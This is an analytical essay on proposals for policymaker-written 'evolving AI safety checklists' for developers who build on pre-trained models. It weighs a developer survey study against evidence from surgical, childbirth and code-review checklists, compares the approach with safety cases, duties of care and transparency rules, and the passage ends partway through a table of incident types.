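# Evolving AI safety checklists: what policymakers could put in them and how to tie them to current mitigations

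## What an AI safety checklist is and where the proposal comes from

An AI safety checklist is a list of concrete actions that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) take to keep their systems from causing harm. Each checklist item specifies an action, who takes it, when, and what evidence shows that they did it. An item might require a team to remove customers' names from a dataset before training on it, or to have a person review any recommendation by a program to fire an employee. Such actions, which make a harm less likely or less severe, are called mitigations. A checklist is "evolving" if the body that publishes it revises it as the known mitigations change.

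The idea that policymakers should write such a list comes from software engineering research. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) asked people who build products on ready-made AI models what worries them and what they do about it. Most knew the dangers well, but what they did about them varied widely, and a large majority said that unclear policy made the job harder. Gao and colleagues proposed a checklist that developers could work through as they build.

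Other fields have used checklists for decades. Aviation's go back to a 1935 accident that killed two expert pilots. The crew had taken off without releasing the gust lock, a device that holds an aircraft's control surfaces still on the ground. Boeing then wrote checklists for its pilots, and regulators now require them, according to *Design approaches for developing quality checklists in healthcare organizations*, a review of how hospitals design checklists.

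### Three kinds of list

Scriven (2000), in *The Logic and Methodology of Checklists*, defines a checklist as any list of factors, properties, criteria or tasks that someone has to consider separately in order to do a job. This definition is broad enough to include three quite different documents about AI safety, and people can easily confuse them when arguing about one.

A pilot's checklist consists of actions, and their order can matter. In Scriven's example, the crew must set an instrument to zero before they read it. Almost every item is also a necessary condition for a safe flight, so one failure is enough reason not to fly. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, the protocol for a hospital study, describes two ways to use such a list. In Read-Do mode, people follow the list as they perform the task. In Do-Confirm mode, they do the work first and then go through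 the list to make sure nothing is missing. An AI developer could use Read-Do while preparing data and Do-Confirm just before release.

A law can also contain a list, of things that a company must publish. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the clearest American example. It took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in a law firm's client alert, DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The full text, which an online archive of AI laws reproduces as AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires the largest AI companies to publish a safety framework, a document saying which risks they test for and what they will do when they find them. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics. They include:

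- the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe;
- the mitigations it applies in response to its assessments;
- its use of outside assessors;
- its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves);
- its response to serious incidents.

With each new model, the company must also publish a report that includes the model's release date, its intended uses, and a summary of the company's catastrophic-risk assessments.

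SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, make no materially false statements about it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But the company still chooses its own mitigations. Read literally, the law would let a company deal with one of the ten topics by honestly describing a weak approach and then following it.

Outsiders also use lists to score companies. The best-known current one may be the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathered public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five of them returned. Seven independent reviewers gave each company a letter grade in each domain, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute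 averaged the grades. Anthropic had the highest average, a C+.

Those 37 indicators inform an outsider's judgement, and nobody at a graded company has to work through them. Scriven's distinction between criteria and indicators is useful here. A criterion is part of what makes a thing good, while an indicator only tends to go along with it. For a wristwatch, accuracy is a criterion and a famous brand name is an indicator. Indicators are often easier to check, but people learn to fake them once they know that a score depends on them. The index mixes the two. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is part of being careful with it. Endorsing a public statement about superintelligence, which also counts towards a company's grade, is at most evidence of an attitude.

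All three kinds of document cover outside testing of models. The Future of Life Institute asks its reviewers to judge the quality of a company's pre-release external testing. California asks the company to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. An item on a list of actions might be that, before release, the product lead gives an outside team a stated number of days with the model and records what the company did about each finding. A developer who has never arranged such a test could start work only from the list item.

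The proposal by Gao and colleagues is for a list of actions.

### Who would write it and who would use it

Most software teams lack the expertise and resources to train a capable model from scratch, so they take a pre-trained model, which someone else has trained on large amounts of general data, and adapt it for their own products. Hugging Face, the largest public registry of these models, holds more than a million models and datasets.

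Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Software Dependencies 2.0*, treat pre-trained models as a new class of software dependency, meaning an outside component that a program relies on. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, note that these models have opaque internals and that their release cycles are faster and less standardised than those of ordinary software libraries. Developers can learn how an open-source library behaves by reading its code, but they learn almost nothing from reading a model's weights, so they depend on testing and on whatever the model's maker chose to document.

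A downstream developer is a person or company that builds software on a model that someone else trained, such as a two-person firm that puts a chatbot on a clinic's booking page. The firm has no say in the model's training, but it decides which model to use, what data to give it, what to let it do and when to switch it off. The European Union's AI Act has a similar but broader term, "downstream provider", which covers anyone providing an AI system that integrates an AI model, even if the model is their own (Sayssa, 2025, *Downstream provider*).

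Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer, which must publish a framework, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

In the proposal, policymakers write the checklist with help from researchers, and developers use it. This gives policymakers a bigger job than California has under SB 53, where companies write their own rules and the state makes them publish and follow them. Policymakers who tell developers which actions to take have to know which actions work and notice when one stops working.

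### How the study was done

Gao and colleagues first posted their paper in March 2025 and have revised it since. The newest version replaces "AI Safety" in the title with "AI Failures", which better fits the study's content. The interviewers asked about AI safety, and participants described concrete engineering problems: false statements that a model presents as fact, leaks of private data, biased output, and unreliable behaviour. When someone brought up carbon emissions or superintelligent machines replacing humanity, the interviewer steered them back. The study therefore covers direct harm from fairly ordinary products, not the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses.

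The evidence came from three sources, the first of which was interviews. The researchers contacted 667 Hugging Face users, scheduled 17 interviews, and completed 13. They added five developers from their own professional network, then excluded two interviews that produced nothing useful, which left 16 to analyse. Each interview lasted about an hour and followed a product from choosing a model, through development and testing, to deployment and maintenance. At each stage, the interviewer first asked what worried the participant, then what they did about it. By the thirteenth interview, new themes had stopped appearing.

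The team then turned those themes into a 43-question survey and ran it on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. Of 130 recruits, they removed 27 who lacked relevant experience, 15 whose accounts of their projects or jobs did not look genuine, and two who failed attention checks. Most of the remaining 86 were not veterans. About half had built one to five products on pre-trained models, and 47% had one or two years of experience with deep learning, the technique behind current AI models.

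The last source was the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that its founder began work on it in late 2018, taking the idea from aviation and nuclear power, which systematically record their failures. Gao and colleagues classified 874 entries downloaded in January 2025 and compared them with what developers had said. They found, among other things, that developers paid less attention to misuse than its share of the incidents warranted.

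### What developers do, and what gets in their way

Few interviewees described looking into a model's risks before committing to it, and those who did often looked only superficially. One said they would open the model's page on Hugging Face or GitHub and read some randomly selected content. Participants put more effort into later stages, but how much varied. Some tested for safety by trying a handful of examples, while others evaluated live data with a combination of automated metrics and human judgement.

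The survey results are consistent with this. Between 24% and 34% of respondents, depending on the kind of failure, gave low priority to keeping documentation. Only 13% gave low priority to adjusting and re-testing a model when the problem was the model's behaviour. These developers are readier to fix problems than to plan or write things down. That is a reasonable argument for a checklist, since checklists have long been used to stop people from skipping steps that don't feel urgent.

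Poor documentation from the makers of models and datasets tied for the highest score of any challenge in the survey, at 4.26 out of 5, yet a sizeable minority of the same respondents gave their own documentation low priority.

As for guidance, 79% agreed that gaps in interpreting safety policy are a challenge. One interviewee's employer banned untrusted third-party libraries but didn't clearly define "untrusted", so the developers sometimes decided for themselves. Other participants had no rule at all. One said, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough." And 86% agreed that gaps in their own technical knowledge of safety terms and techniques are also a challenge.

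The paper's most vivid example concerns sensitive data. Company policy requires one participant, P6, to encrypt datasets before transferring them. Another, P2, works in a small team that relies on an unenforced verbal agreement that devices holding sensitive data will not leave the office. Gao and colleagues present this as a contrast between a large company and a small one, but their table of participants lists P6's organisation as small. If the table is right, the example is weak evidence about the effect of company size. It still shows how much difference a written rule makes, and a rule like "encrypt the dataset before transfer" could go into a checklist almost unchanged.

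How much of the developers' trouble comes from missing guidance is harder to say. These are the shares of respondents who agreed that each problem was a challenge:

| Challenge | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Models are hard to interpret | 87% |
| Gaps in technical knowledge | 86% |
| Lack of benchmarks and evaluation methods | 85% |
| Lack of systems for monitoring deployed software | 85% |
| Unreliable methods | 84% |
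| Too few people, especially specialists | 83% |
| Difficulty monitoring and updating models | 83% |
| Gaps in interpreting safety policy | 79% |
| Too little money and time | 74% |
| Safety measures that cost performance | 64% |

Policy gaps rank in the lower half of the challenges. More importantly, respondents rated each challenge separately and could agree with all of them, as they mostly did. According to a July 2025 version of the paper, insufficient policy guidance is the primary challenge and is present throughout the development process. But that version's chart of challenges by stage also shows a lack of money and time at every stage.

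So the survey supports a weaker claim than the paper's, though still a useful one. Missing guidance is one obstacle among many, and a checklist could plausibly help with it and with the knowledge gaps by naming a technique and pointing to instructions for using it. A checklist cannot make a model easier to interpret or supply a benchmark that nobody has built. It could also worsen the staff shortage, which tied with poor documentation for the highest score, because every item adds work. One participant said, "you don't have any specialist for the AI safety," so a checklist would have to be usable by non-specialists to help that team.

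### What the authors recommend

Gao and colleagues argue that existing frameworks and question banks emphasise principles over concrete actions at each stage of development. They recommend that policymakers develop evolving AI safety checklists, with practical guidance that links to the most effective and current mitigation strategies. The checklists would set out specific actions for different safety concerns and stages of product development. Gao and colleagues expect them to help most in small companies and open-source projects, where safety norms are often missing.

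Linking the checklist to current mitigations is meant to help downstream developers, who struggle to keep up with new methods for detecting bias, filtering harmful output and monitoring deployed models. The paper returns to this problem several times. It advises developers to follow new research through papers and through sites such as Reddit and Twitter, but warns that some of what they find there will be wrong. A maintained list would serve a two-person firm better, and this is probably the best practical argument for having a public body do the reading once for everyone.

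The paper considers one predecessor, the Deon Ethics Checklist, and cites earlier research that found such AI ethics checklists hard for downstream developers to access and use. It says that no concrete checklist for mitigating AI failures exists yet. It also suggests that, if its proposed checklist works, policy bodies could later build an automated assessment on top of it and award tiered certificates to software that meets its requirements. The paper does not develop this idea far.

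The newest version adds a caveat that safety engineers have long raised: checklists are not enough to guarantee a safe system. Gao and colleagues write that a checklist cannot replace rigorous hazard analysis, which is a systematic search for the ways a system could do harm. It also cannot replace a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. They call the checklist a "transitional tool" for general-purpose software, and above all for teams with no formal safety practice and few resources to start one. On that reading, it is fair to compare a checklist for P2's team with the verbal agreement the team has now. The same argument would not apply to a company that could afford hazard analysis.

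### How much weight the study can bear

The study relies on what developers said they do, and the researchers did not watch anyone work or inspect any product. They asked about worries before practices, hoping to keep participants close to real experience. That may have helped, but people who have just listed their product's dangers also have a reason to sound diligent. If participants exaggerated their diligence, real practice is worse than the paper reports, and the case for some kind of guidance is stronger.

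The interview sample is small and self-selected. The authors sent 667 invitations and scheduled 17 interviews, a response rate of 2.55%, which they describe as similar to other software engineering studies. People who agree to spend an hour talking about AI safety probably care about it more than those who don't. According to the paper's table, seven of the 16 participants analysed were in large organisations, three in medium-sized ones, five in small ones and one in open source. The proposed checklist is mainly for small companies and open-source projects, but only six of the interviews were with people from those groups.

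Only two of the 16 worked on safety-critical systems, and the authors warn that their findings may not apply there because the rules are usually much stricter. They also limit their claims to software that works with language and images. They did not study agents, which are AI systems that break a task into steps and carry them out with some independence. However, they suspect that poor documentation and weak monitoring would do more damage in a system that combines several models. The first version of the paper appeared in March 2025, so the fieldwork is older than the latest revision suggests.

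The study's largest gap is that it contains no checklist. Gao and colleagues present evidence about the need for one, but they did not draft items or ask developers to try any, so they have no data on whether a checklist changes what people do. Nobody has yet tested, for example, whether P2's team would encrypt its data if given a checklist that included that step.

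## Deciding whether a checklist is the right tool

Before drafting checklist items, policymakers need some reason to think that a checklist would change what developers do. The best evidence comes from studies of checklists in surgery, childbirth and code review. Their results range from a near-halving of deaths to no detectable change, and the reasons for these differences matter more for AI than an average would.

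### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) meant its Surgical Safety Checklist to work in any hospital in the world. It has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. The items are basic checks, such as confirming the patient's identity and operation, checking that the patient received any antibiotics within the last hour, and counting the sponges.

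Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from a 744-bed hospital in Toronto to a rural one in Tanzania with three operating rooms. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 afterwards. They had no control group and compared each hospital with itself a few months earlier.

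From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and all of them adopted one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before adoption with those in the three months after, covering more than 215,000 procedures at 101 hospitals.

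Neither study assigned the checklist at random. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) came closer to a proper experiment. Five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist one after another, in a randomly drawn order, so the specialties still waiting served as a comparison.

| Study | Deaths | Complications |
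|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, all eight hospitals | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| The four of those in high-income countries | 0.9% to 0.6% (not significant) | 10.3% to 7.1% |
| Urbach and colleagues, 101 Ontario hospitals | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues, two Norwegian hospitals | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 11.5% |

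"Not significant" means that chance alone could plausibly have produced the change. None of the studies found a significant fall in deaths across its hospitals in rich countries, so they disagree less about deaths than their reputations suggest. The Ontario data are consistent with anything from a 20% drop in the odds of death to a 3% rise, a range that includes a modest benefit but not a halving.

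The studies disagree mainly about complications. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, since Urbach and colleagues used administrative records, which they concede could have obscured a change. But the Norwegian team also used routine hospital codes, which it checked against medical records, and found a large fall in complications, so poor records probably don't explain all of the disagreement.

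The researchers in the 2009 study tracked six of the list's steps. At one high-income hospital, staff performed all six for 94% of patients both before and after the list was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The list can't have worked there by getting staff to do those six things. It may have worked through the team briefings, which the researchers couldn't measure. Or staff may have been more careful because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect), which Haynes and colleagues say they cannot separate from the effect of the list.

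The mechanism is much easier to believe at a hospital in one of the poorer countries, where the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%. Sponge counts rose from 0% to 92% of operations, and the rate of surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

### Lists that people ticked but did not perform

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations in every period after June 2010, but interviews with the people who used it suggest that they did not always use it fully. If they had, the checklist itself would look ineffective.

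For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus, Urbach and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada in 2011, 17 of them in Ontario. Most said that teams went through the surgical safety checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it wasn't. An Ontario surgeon said that nurses are "biased to mark it complete" because otherwise a manager will ask why the operation went ahead. Hospitals had also rewritten the checklist to fit existing routines, sometimes removing the points where the whole team was supposed to stop and talk. Many had announced it by memo, with little training.

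These accounts come from a small minority who agreed to an interview, so they don't show how often the ticks were false. Still, other researchers have seen the same thing. *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* reports that fieldworkers watched a nurse in a low-income country fill in the form alone during an operation and put it on top of a cupboard. In the two British hospitals they visited, staff read the checks aloud and completed all the paperwork, but some people carried on with other tasks during the reading.

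In Norway, by contrast, members of the research team gave advice in the operating rooms, met with the surgical teams two weeks and two months after the checklist was introduced, and put compliance figures on posters outside the doors. Norway's compliance figures were much lower than Ontario's, but its results were better. Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*, report that staff at the larger hospital completed all three parts in 76% of the procedures they analysed and skipped the list altogether in 11%. These numbers aren't strictly comparable with Ontario's, which counted whether staff had used a checklist at all.

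The same 2019 analysis traces part of the improvement to particular steps. The share of procedures with antibiotics given before the incision, which protects better than giving them afterward, rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, and the surgical infection rate fell from 7.4% to 3.6%.

Comparing operations where staff completed the list with operations where they didn't can exaggerate the list's effect. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed the whole checklist and did not fall among the rest. They warn that selection probably explains much of that difference. Teams skip checklists in emergencies and when a patient is deteriorating, and those patients die more often whether or not the team completes the list. The Norwegian result is less vulnerable to this problem. Complications fell by 8.4 percentage points in operations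 where staff used the full list, and by 7.5 points when the researchers included every operation after the list's introduction.

Compliance also tends to fade. *Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital* reports that it peaked at 60% while managers were introducing the checklist, then dropped to 29.4%. Staff used the checklist less at night and in emergencies, and most often skipped the last part, which came after the surgery was over. The equivalent in an AI checklist is anything a team is meant to do after launch, when attention has moved to the next product.

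### Steps that people performed without any benefit

A trial of the WHO's childbirth checklist in India found a different kind of failure. *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* reports on the trial, which covered more than 157,000 births in 60 matched pairs of health facilities in Uttar Pradesh. Researchers assigned one facility in each pair to eight months of coaching in using the checklist.

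The coaching improved birth attendants' practice. After two months, attendants at the coached facilities carried out 73% of 18 essential practices, compared with 42% elsewhere. At 12 months, after the coaching had ended, the figures were 62% and 44%. Observers recorded these figures while watching births, so they don't reflect false ticks on the checklist. But the combined rate of deaths and serious harm to mothers was 15.1% with the checklist and 15.3% without it.

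So people can follow a checklist without any benefit. Perhaps the deaths had causes other than the missing practices, or practice improved too little, or staff lacked the skills and equipment to handle the emergencies they spotted. This is a serious warning for AI, because a policymaker could easily measure whether developers follow a checklist and never find out whether it prevents harm.

Reviews of the surgical research are no more reassuring about the average effect of checklists. *Safety of surgery* assesses the meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies). It notes that they agree checklists are linked to fewer deaths and complications, but it rates confidence in them as critically low. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, found that the checklist did not consistently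 reduce complications after surgery.

### When a plain instruction does as well

Surgery is very different from software development, and the closest experiment to what an AI developer would do with a checklist concerns code review, in which a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change before it goes into the product. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws: it wrote users' unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break.

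The researchers randomly assigned each reviewer to one of four groups. The first got no special instructions. The second heard that the researchers were interested in security problems. The third heard the same and also got a 22-item security checklist, shortened from a well-known industry one. The fourth got a seven-item checklist containing only items relevant to the code under review, which is about as well targeted as a checklist could be.

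| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 46% | 61% |
| The same, plus 22-item checklist | 46% | 57% |
| The same, plus 7-item tailored checklist | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 reviewers is 68%.)

Nearly all the improvement came from telling reviewers to look for flaws. Braz and colleagues say this instruction made detection eight times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference when an event is common. Across both flaws, reviewers without the instruction caught 12%, and reviewers with it, whether or not they had a checklist, caught 54%, about four and a half times as many. Neither checklist produced a statistically significant further improvement.

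This experiment supports telling developers to stop and look for a specific kind of problem, but listing what to look for brought no extra benefit. It therefore doesn't directly support AI safety checklists, although Gao and colleagues cite it in support of their proposal for them.

The result doesn't rule out a useful benefit from the tailored list. The groups were small, and the uncertainty range for the list's effect on finding the weak algorithm runs from less than half the odds to about four times the odds. Some participants also admitted reading the checklist only after their review, or ignoring it. Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 said it helped, for instance by prompting them to return to a line they had passed over.

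Most reviewers who missed MD5 despite having a checklist said they didn't know enough. One wrote, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable." A question about whether the encryption is strong enough doesn't help a reviewer who thinks it is. An item listing MD5 as unacceptable might have helped, but the experiment didn't test one.

Checklists also have a practical use. In the experiment, a researcher gave the instruction to look for security problems. In a company, someone has to remember to give it every time, and a checklist is a simple way to make sure that happens. This evidence suggests that a good AI safety checklist would have a few items that each make a developer stop and examine one kind of failure, without needing dozens to cover every variety.

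### Checklists for AI teams and AI researchers

Research on AI checklists has mostly examined what practitioners want from them. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes a fairness checklist developed with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Fairness here means that a system doesn't work worse for some groups of people than for others, or harm them more. The practitioners said that fairness work usually depended on individuals who cared about it and did it informally, often without much support. A checklist could give those people something official to point to when a colleague wanted to skip a step.

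They also worried that a list would reduce hard questions to yes-or-no answers, and that teams would ignore one that didn't fit the way they already worked. The resulting checklist is therefore meant to start discussions at each stage of a project. The design is thoughtful, and policymakers can learn from it how to make a list that teams might accept. But the study didn't test whether using the checklist on a product made the product fairer.

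Machine-learning conferences have gone further and made authors complete a checklist stating whether they have reported details such as the settings they used and the code that produced their results. NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, introduced its checklist in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of accepted papers that came with code rose from about half to about three-quarters in a year. But NeurIPS also began to expect authors to submit code in 2019, so the checklist can't account for the whole increase.

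In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) studied a similar checklist at language processing conferences and found that authors reported more of the listed details after it was introduced. Papers with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. This could be because careful researchers write better papers, but the pattern also gives every author a reason to answer "yes".

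Both studies measured what authors disclosed, not whether other people could then reproduce the results. The Indian trial showed that people can complete the listed steps without getting the intended outcome.

### Conditions under which a checklist helps

Taken together, these studies suggest that a checklist is worth having when three things are true of the steps on it.

**People know that the step reduces the harm.** Antibiotics before an incision prevent infections, and surgeons knew this long before the step was on a checklist. The childbirth checklist also contained accepted practices, yet doing more of them made no difference in Uttar Pradesh. So the evidence should come from a setting like the one where people will use the checklist.

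**A checklist suits people who are able to do the step they skip.** Most of the reviewers who overlooked the logged password could have recognised it, and many did once they were told to look. Reviewers who didn't know that MD5 was broken lacked knowledge that a reminder can't supply. Most developers in Gao and colleagues' survey reported similar gaps, so AI checklists will often not meet this condition unless their items supply the missing knowledge.

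**Someone else can see whether it happened.** The operating team in Norway worked with observers present. Ontario's ministry had only the hospitals' own reports.

Encrypting a dataset before sending it to a colleague works well as a checklist item because any developer can do it with free tools, the benefit is well established, and it is easy to check whether a file is encrypted. "Make sure the model doesn't discriminate" fails on all three counts because it names no step. Comparing error rates between men and women is a better item, but it leaves open what gap is acceptable and whether closing it would make the product fairer.

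### The box-ticking objection

The usual objection to safety checklists is that people fill in the form instead of doing the work. Ontario's experience shows that this is a real risk. It can also do more harm than wasting time, because a manager who sees a completed form has less reason to ask questions than one who sees no form. Some of the staff Gagliardi and colleagues interviewed also resented the checklist. An anaesthetist in British Columbia said it had been forced on them and had hurt morale.

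Defenders of checklists can reply that the problem is in how institutions use them. A hospital that publishes its completion rate and questions staff only about empty boxes encourages them to tick boxes whether or not they did the checks. The Norwegian hospitals also tracked completion, but they had people in the room, and their figure was believable. This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it means checklists are more expensive than they look. Policymakers who budget only for the document, and not for the training and observation that seem to separate Norway from Ontario, should expect results like Ontario's.

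A second reply is that a false tick is at least a specific false statement. If a developer ticks "tested with 50 attempts to extract another customer's data" but cannot produce test results, an inspector knows exactly what is missing. It is much harder to show that a developer has failed to "take safety seriously", so a checklist loses this advantage if its items are vague.

The last reply is that the alternatives suffer from the same disease.

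### Three alternatives, on one hazard

A two-person firm might put a chatbot that can look up appointments on a clinic's booking page. The hazard is that it tells one patient about another's appointments. A checklist would address this with one or two items requiring the developer, before launch, to restrict each session to the signed-in patient's records, then try a stated number of times to access another patient's records and keep the results. A regulator could use other instruments for the same hazard.

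**A safety case** starts from the conclusion. The developer claims that the chatbot will not disclose a patient's records to anyone else, then breaks that claim into smaller ones that would together make it true. The smaller claims are that the database returns only the signed-in patient's records, that nobody can sign in as someone else by talking to the chatbot, and that conversation logs don't leak between patients. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a test result or a design document, and a reviewer looks for claims that are missing or badly supported.

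This method can turn up a hazard that no list mentions. Someone who has to argue that *nothing* leaks will eventually ask about the reminder emails, which the checklist's author may never have thought of. That is a strong reason to choose this method for a new kind of system, whose important dangers may not be on any list. The method also puts the burden of proof on the developer.

Writing a safety case takes skill, though, and reviewing one takes just as much. Because the author starts from the conclusion that the system is safe, they can easily collect only evidence that supports it. In the best-known example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave,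 the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for some 30 years, and that writing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. He concluded that competent work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

Safety cases can become a bureaucratic exercise, just as checklists can. The Nimrod's engineers treated their safety case as a form to fill in, even though it demanded far more than any checklist. The chatbot firm more likely couldn't write a decent safety case at all, so it would download a template and change the names.

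**A general legal duty**, or principle, would require the firm to take reasonable care to keep patients' records private, but let it choose how. Lawyers contrast principles with rules, which specify the conduct. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett and colleagues offer a framework for choosing between them. It covers how specific a requirement should be and who should set the details, since a legislature can leave them to a regulator or to the companies. They apply it to nine safety practices for frontier AI, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and monitoring for misuse.

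For now they favour principles, with regulators closely monitoring how companies comply and building up their own expertise. They expect the requirements to become more like rules as safety practices mature. They reason that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that the companies are best placed to improve them. A detailed rule written under those conditions may require the wrong thing, and companies might keep doing it long after the mistake is known. A duty of care also covers the reminder emails, even if nobody thought of them in advance.

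This argument is strong for frontier developers, but for the chatbot firm the opposite is true on almost every point. Leaking customer records is an old and well-understood risk, the basic precautions are mature, and two people building a booking page will not invent better ones. Telling them to take reasonable care does not tell them which precautions to take. The developers in Gao and colleagues' study who had to avoid "untrusted" libraries faced much the same difficulty. And because courts and regulators often decide what a duty of care requires only afterwards, some patients may lose their privacy before the firm finds out what was reasonable.

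**Mandated transparency** would require the firm to publish how it protects patients' records, without telling it what to do. John Bailey defends this approach for frontier AI in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Of the options, this one requires the government to know the least, because officials can ask a company which mitigation it uses without knowing which one is right. A company that finds something better can switch without waiting for anyone to amend a law. Published methods also let researchers compare companies, which gives the government a basis for any rules it later wants to write.

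Transparency works only if someone reads what companies publish and can impose consequences for a bad answer. Journalists, investors and rival laboratories read the safety frameworks of the largest AI companies. Few people will read the privacy statement of a clinic's booking chatbot, and patients who need an appointment are especially unlikely to.

Ontario's checklist policy is useful evidence here too, because the ministry relied mainly on public reporting. Hospitals published high completion rates, but Urbach and colleagues found no significant effect on deaths or complications. The comparison is imperfect because the hospitals were reporting on a prescribed list, while Bailey would let companies choose their own methods. But in both cases the public sees what an organisation writes about itself, and a company's description of its own safety work is harder to check than the number of operations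 with a completed form.

### A short decision procedure

A policymaker with a particular hazard in mind could ask these questions in order.

1. **Is there a known step that reduces this hazard, in products like these?** If there isn't, a checklist has nothing to put on it. For a developer with the staff to do so, require a safety case. Smaller developers will need a general duty, with research and guidance to follow.
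2. **Could the developers who skip the step do it tomorrow?** If they lack knowledge that fits in a sentence or a link, put it in the item. If they lack a tool, a specialist or a test that nobody has built yet, pay for that first.
3. **Can someone outside the team tell whether it was done?** If so, use a checklist. If not, try rewriting the item so that doing it leaves a record, and fall back on a legal duty if that fails.
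4. **How bad would it be if the list left something out?** Where the answer is a leaked appointment, the checklist plus an ordinary duty of care is probably enough. Where many people could die, add a safety case, and have reviewers who don't work for the developer try to break it.
5. **Will anyone capable of judging the developer's methods read about them?** If so, require publication as well. It costs little compared with the rest, and it helps officials see when the answer to the first question has changed.

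The chatbot firm would therefore get a short checklist, backed by the privacy law that already applies to it. A company selling software that ranks job applicants would get a checklist for routine work, such as comparing error rates between groups, and a legal duty covering the forms of discrimination those comparisons miss.

All four instruments would apply to a frontier developer, each to a different part of its work. Restricting which employees can copy a model's weights is a known step that an outsider can verify, so it belongs on a checklist. Deciding whether a model that might help someone make a biological weapon is safe to release calls for a safety case, because no list of completed steps would settle the question. Publication lets outsiders examine the reasoning, and the general duty covers risks that neither the company nor its reviewers anticipated.

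## Choosing items for developers who build on existing models

A two-person firm will not work through a hundred items, and even the 22-item list in the code-review experiment did no better than a plain instruction. A list for small companies and open-source projects therefore has to leave out most items and keep those that prevent common or serious harm and that developers tend to skip.

### What goes wrong, and what developers worry about

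Gao and colleagues asked developers to rate eight kinds of failure by importance, then sorted downloaded incidents into the same eight kinds. Two of the eight kinds concern training data, one covering the pre-training data that the model's maker used and the other covering the fine-tuning data that a downstream developer adds to adapt the model to a particular job.

| Kind of failure | Share of incidents | Rating out of 5 | Rank by incidents | Rank by rating |
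|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable output | 50.3% | 4.27 | 1 | 6 |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 32.4% | 4.24 | 2 | 7 |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 30.9% | 4.21 | 3 | 8 |
| Malicious use | 27.7% | 4.35 | 4 | 4= |
| Problems in fine-tuning data | 7.6% | 4.56 | 5 | 1 |
| Poor storage, access or transfer of data and models | 3.1% | 4.35 | 6 | 4= |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 2.1% | 4.55 | 7 | 2 |
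| Problems in pre-training data | 0.5% | 4.52 | 8 | 3 |

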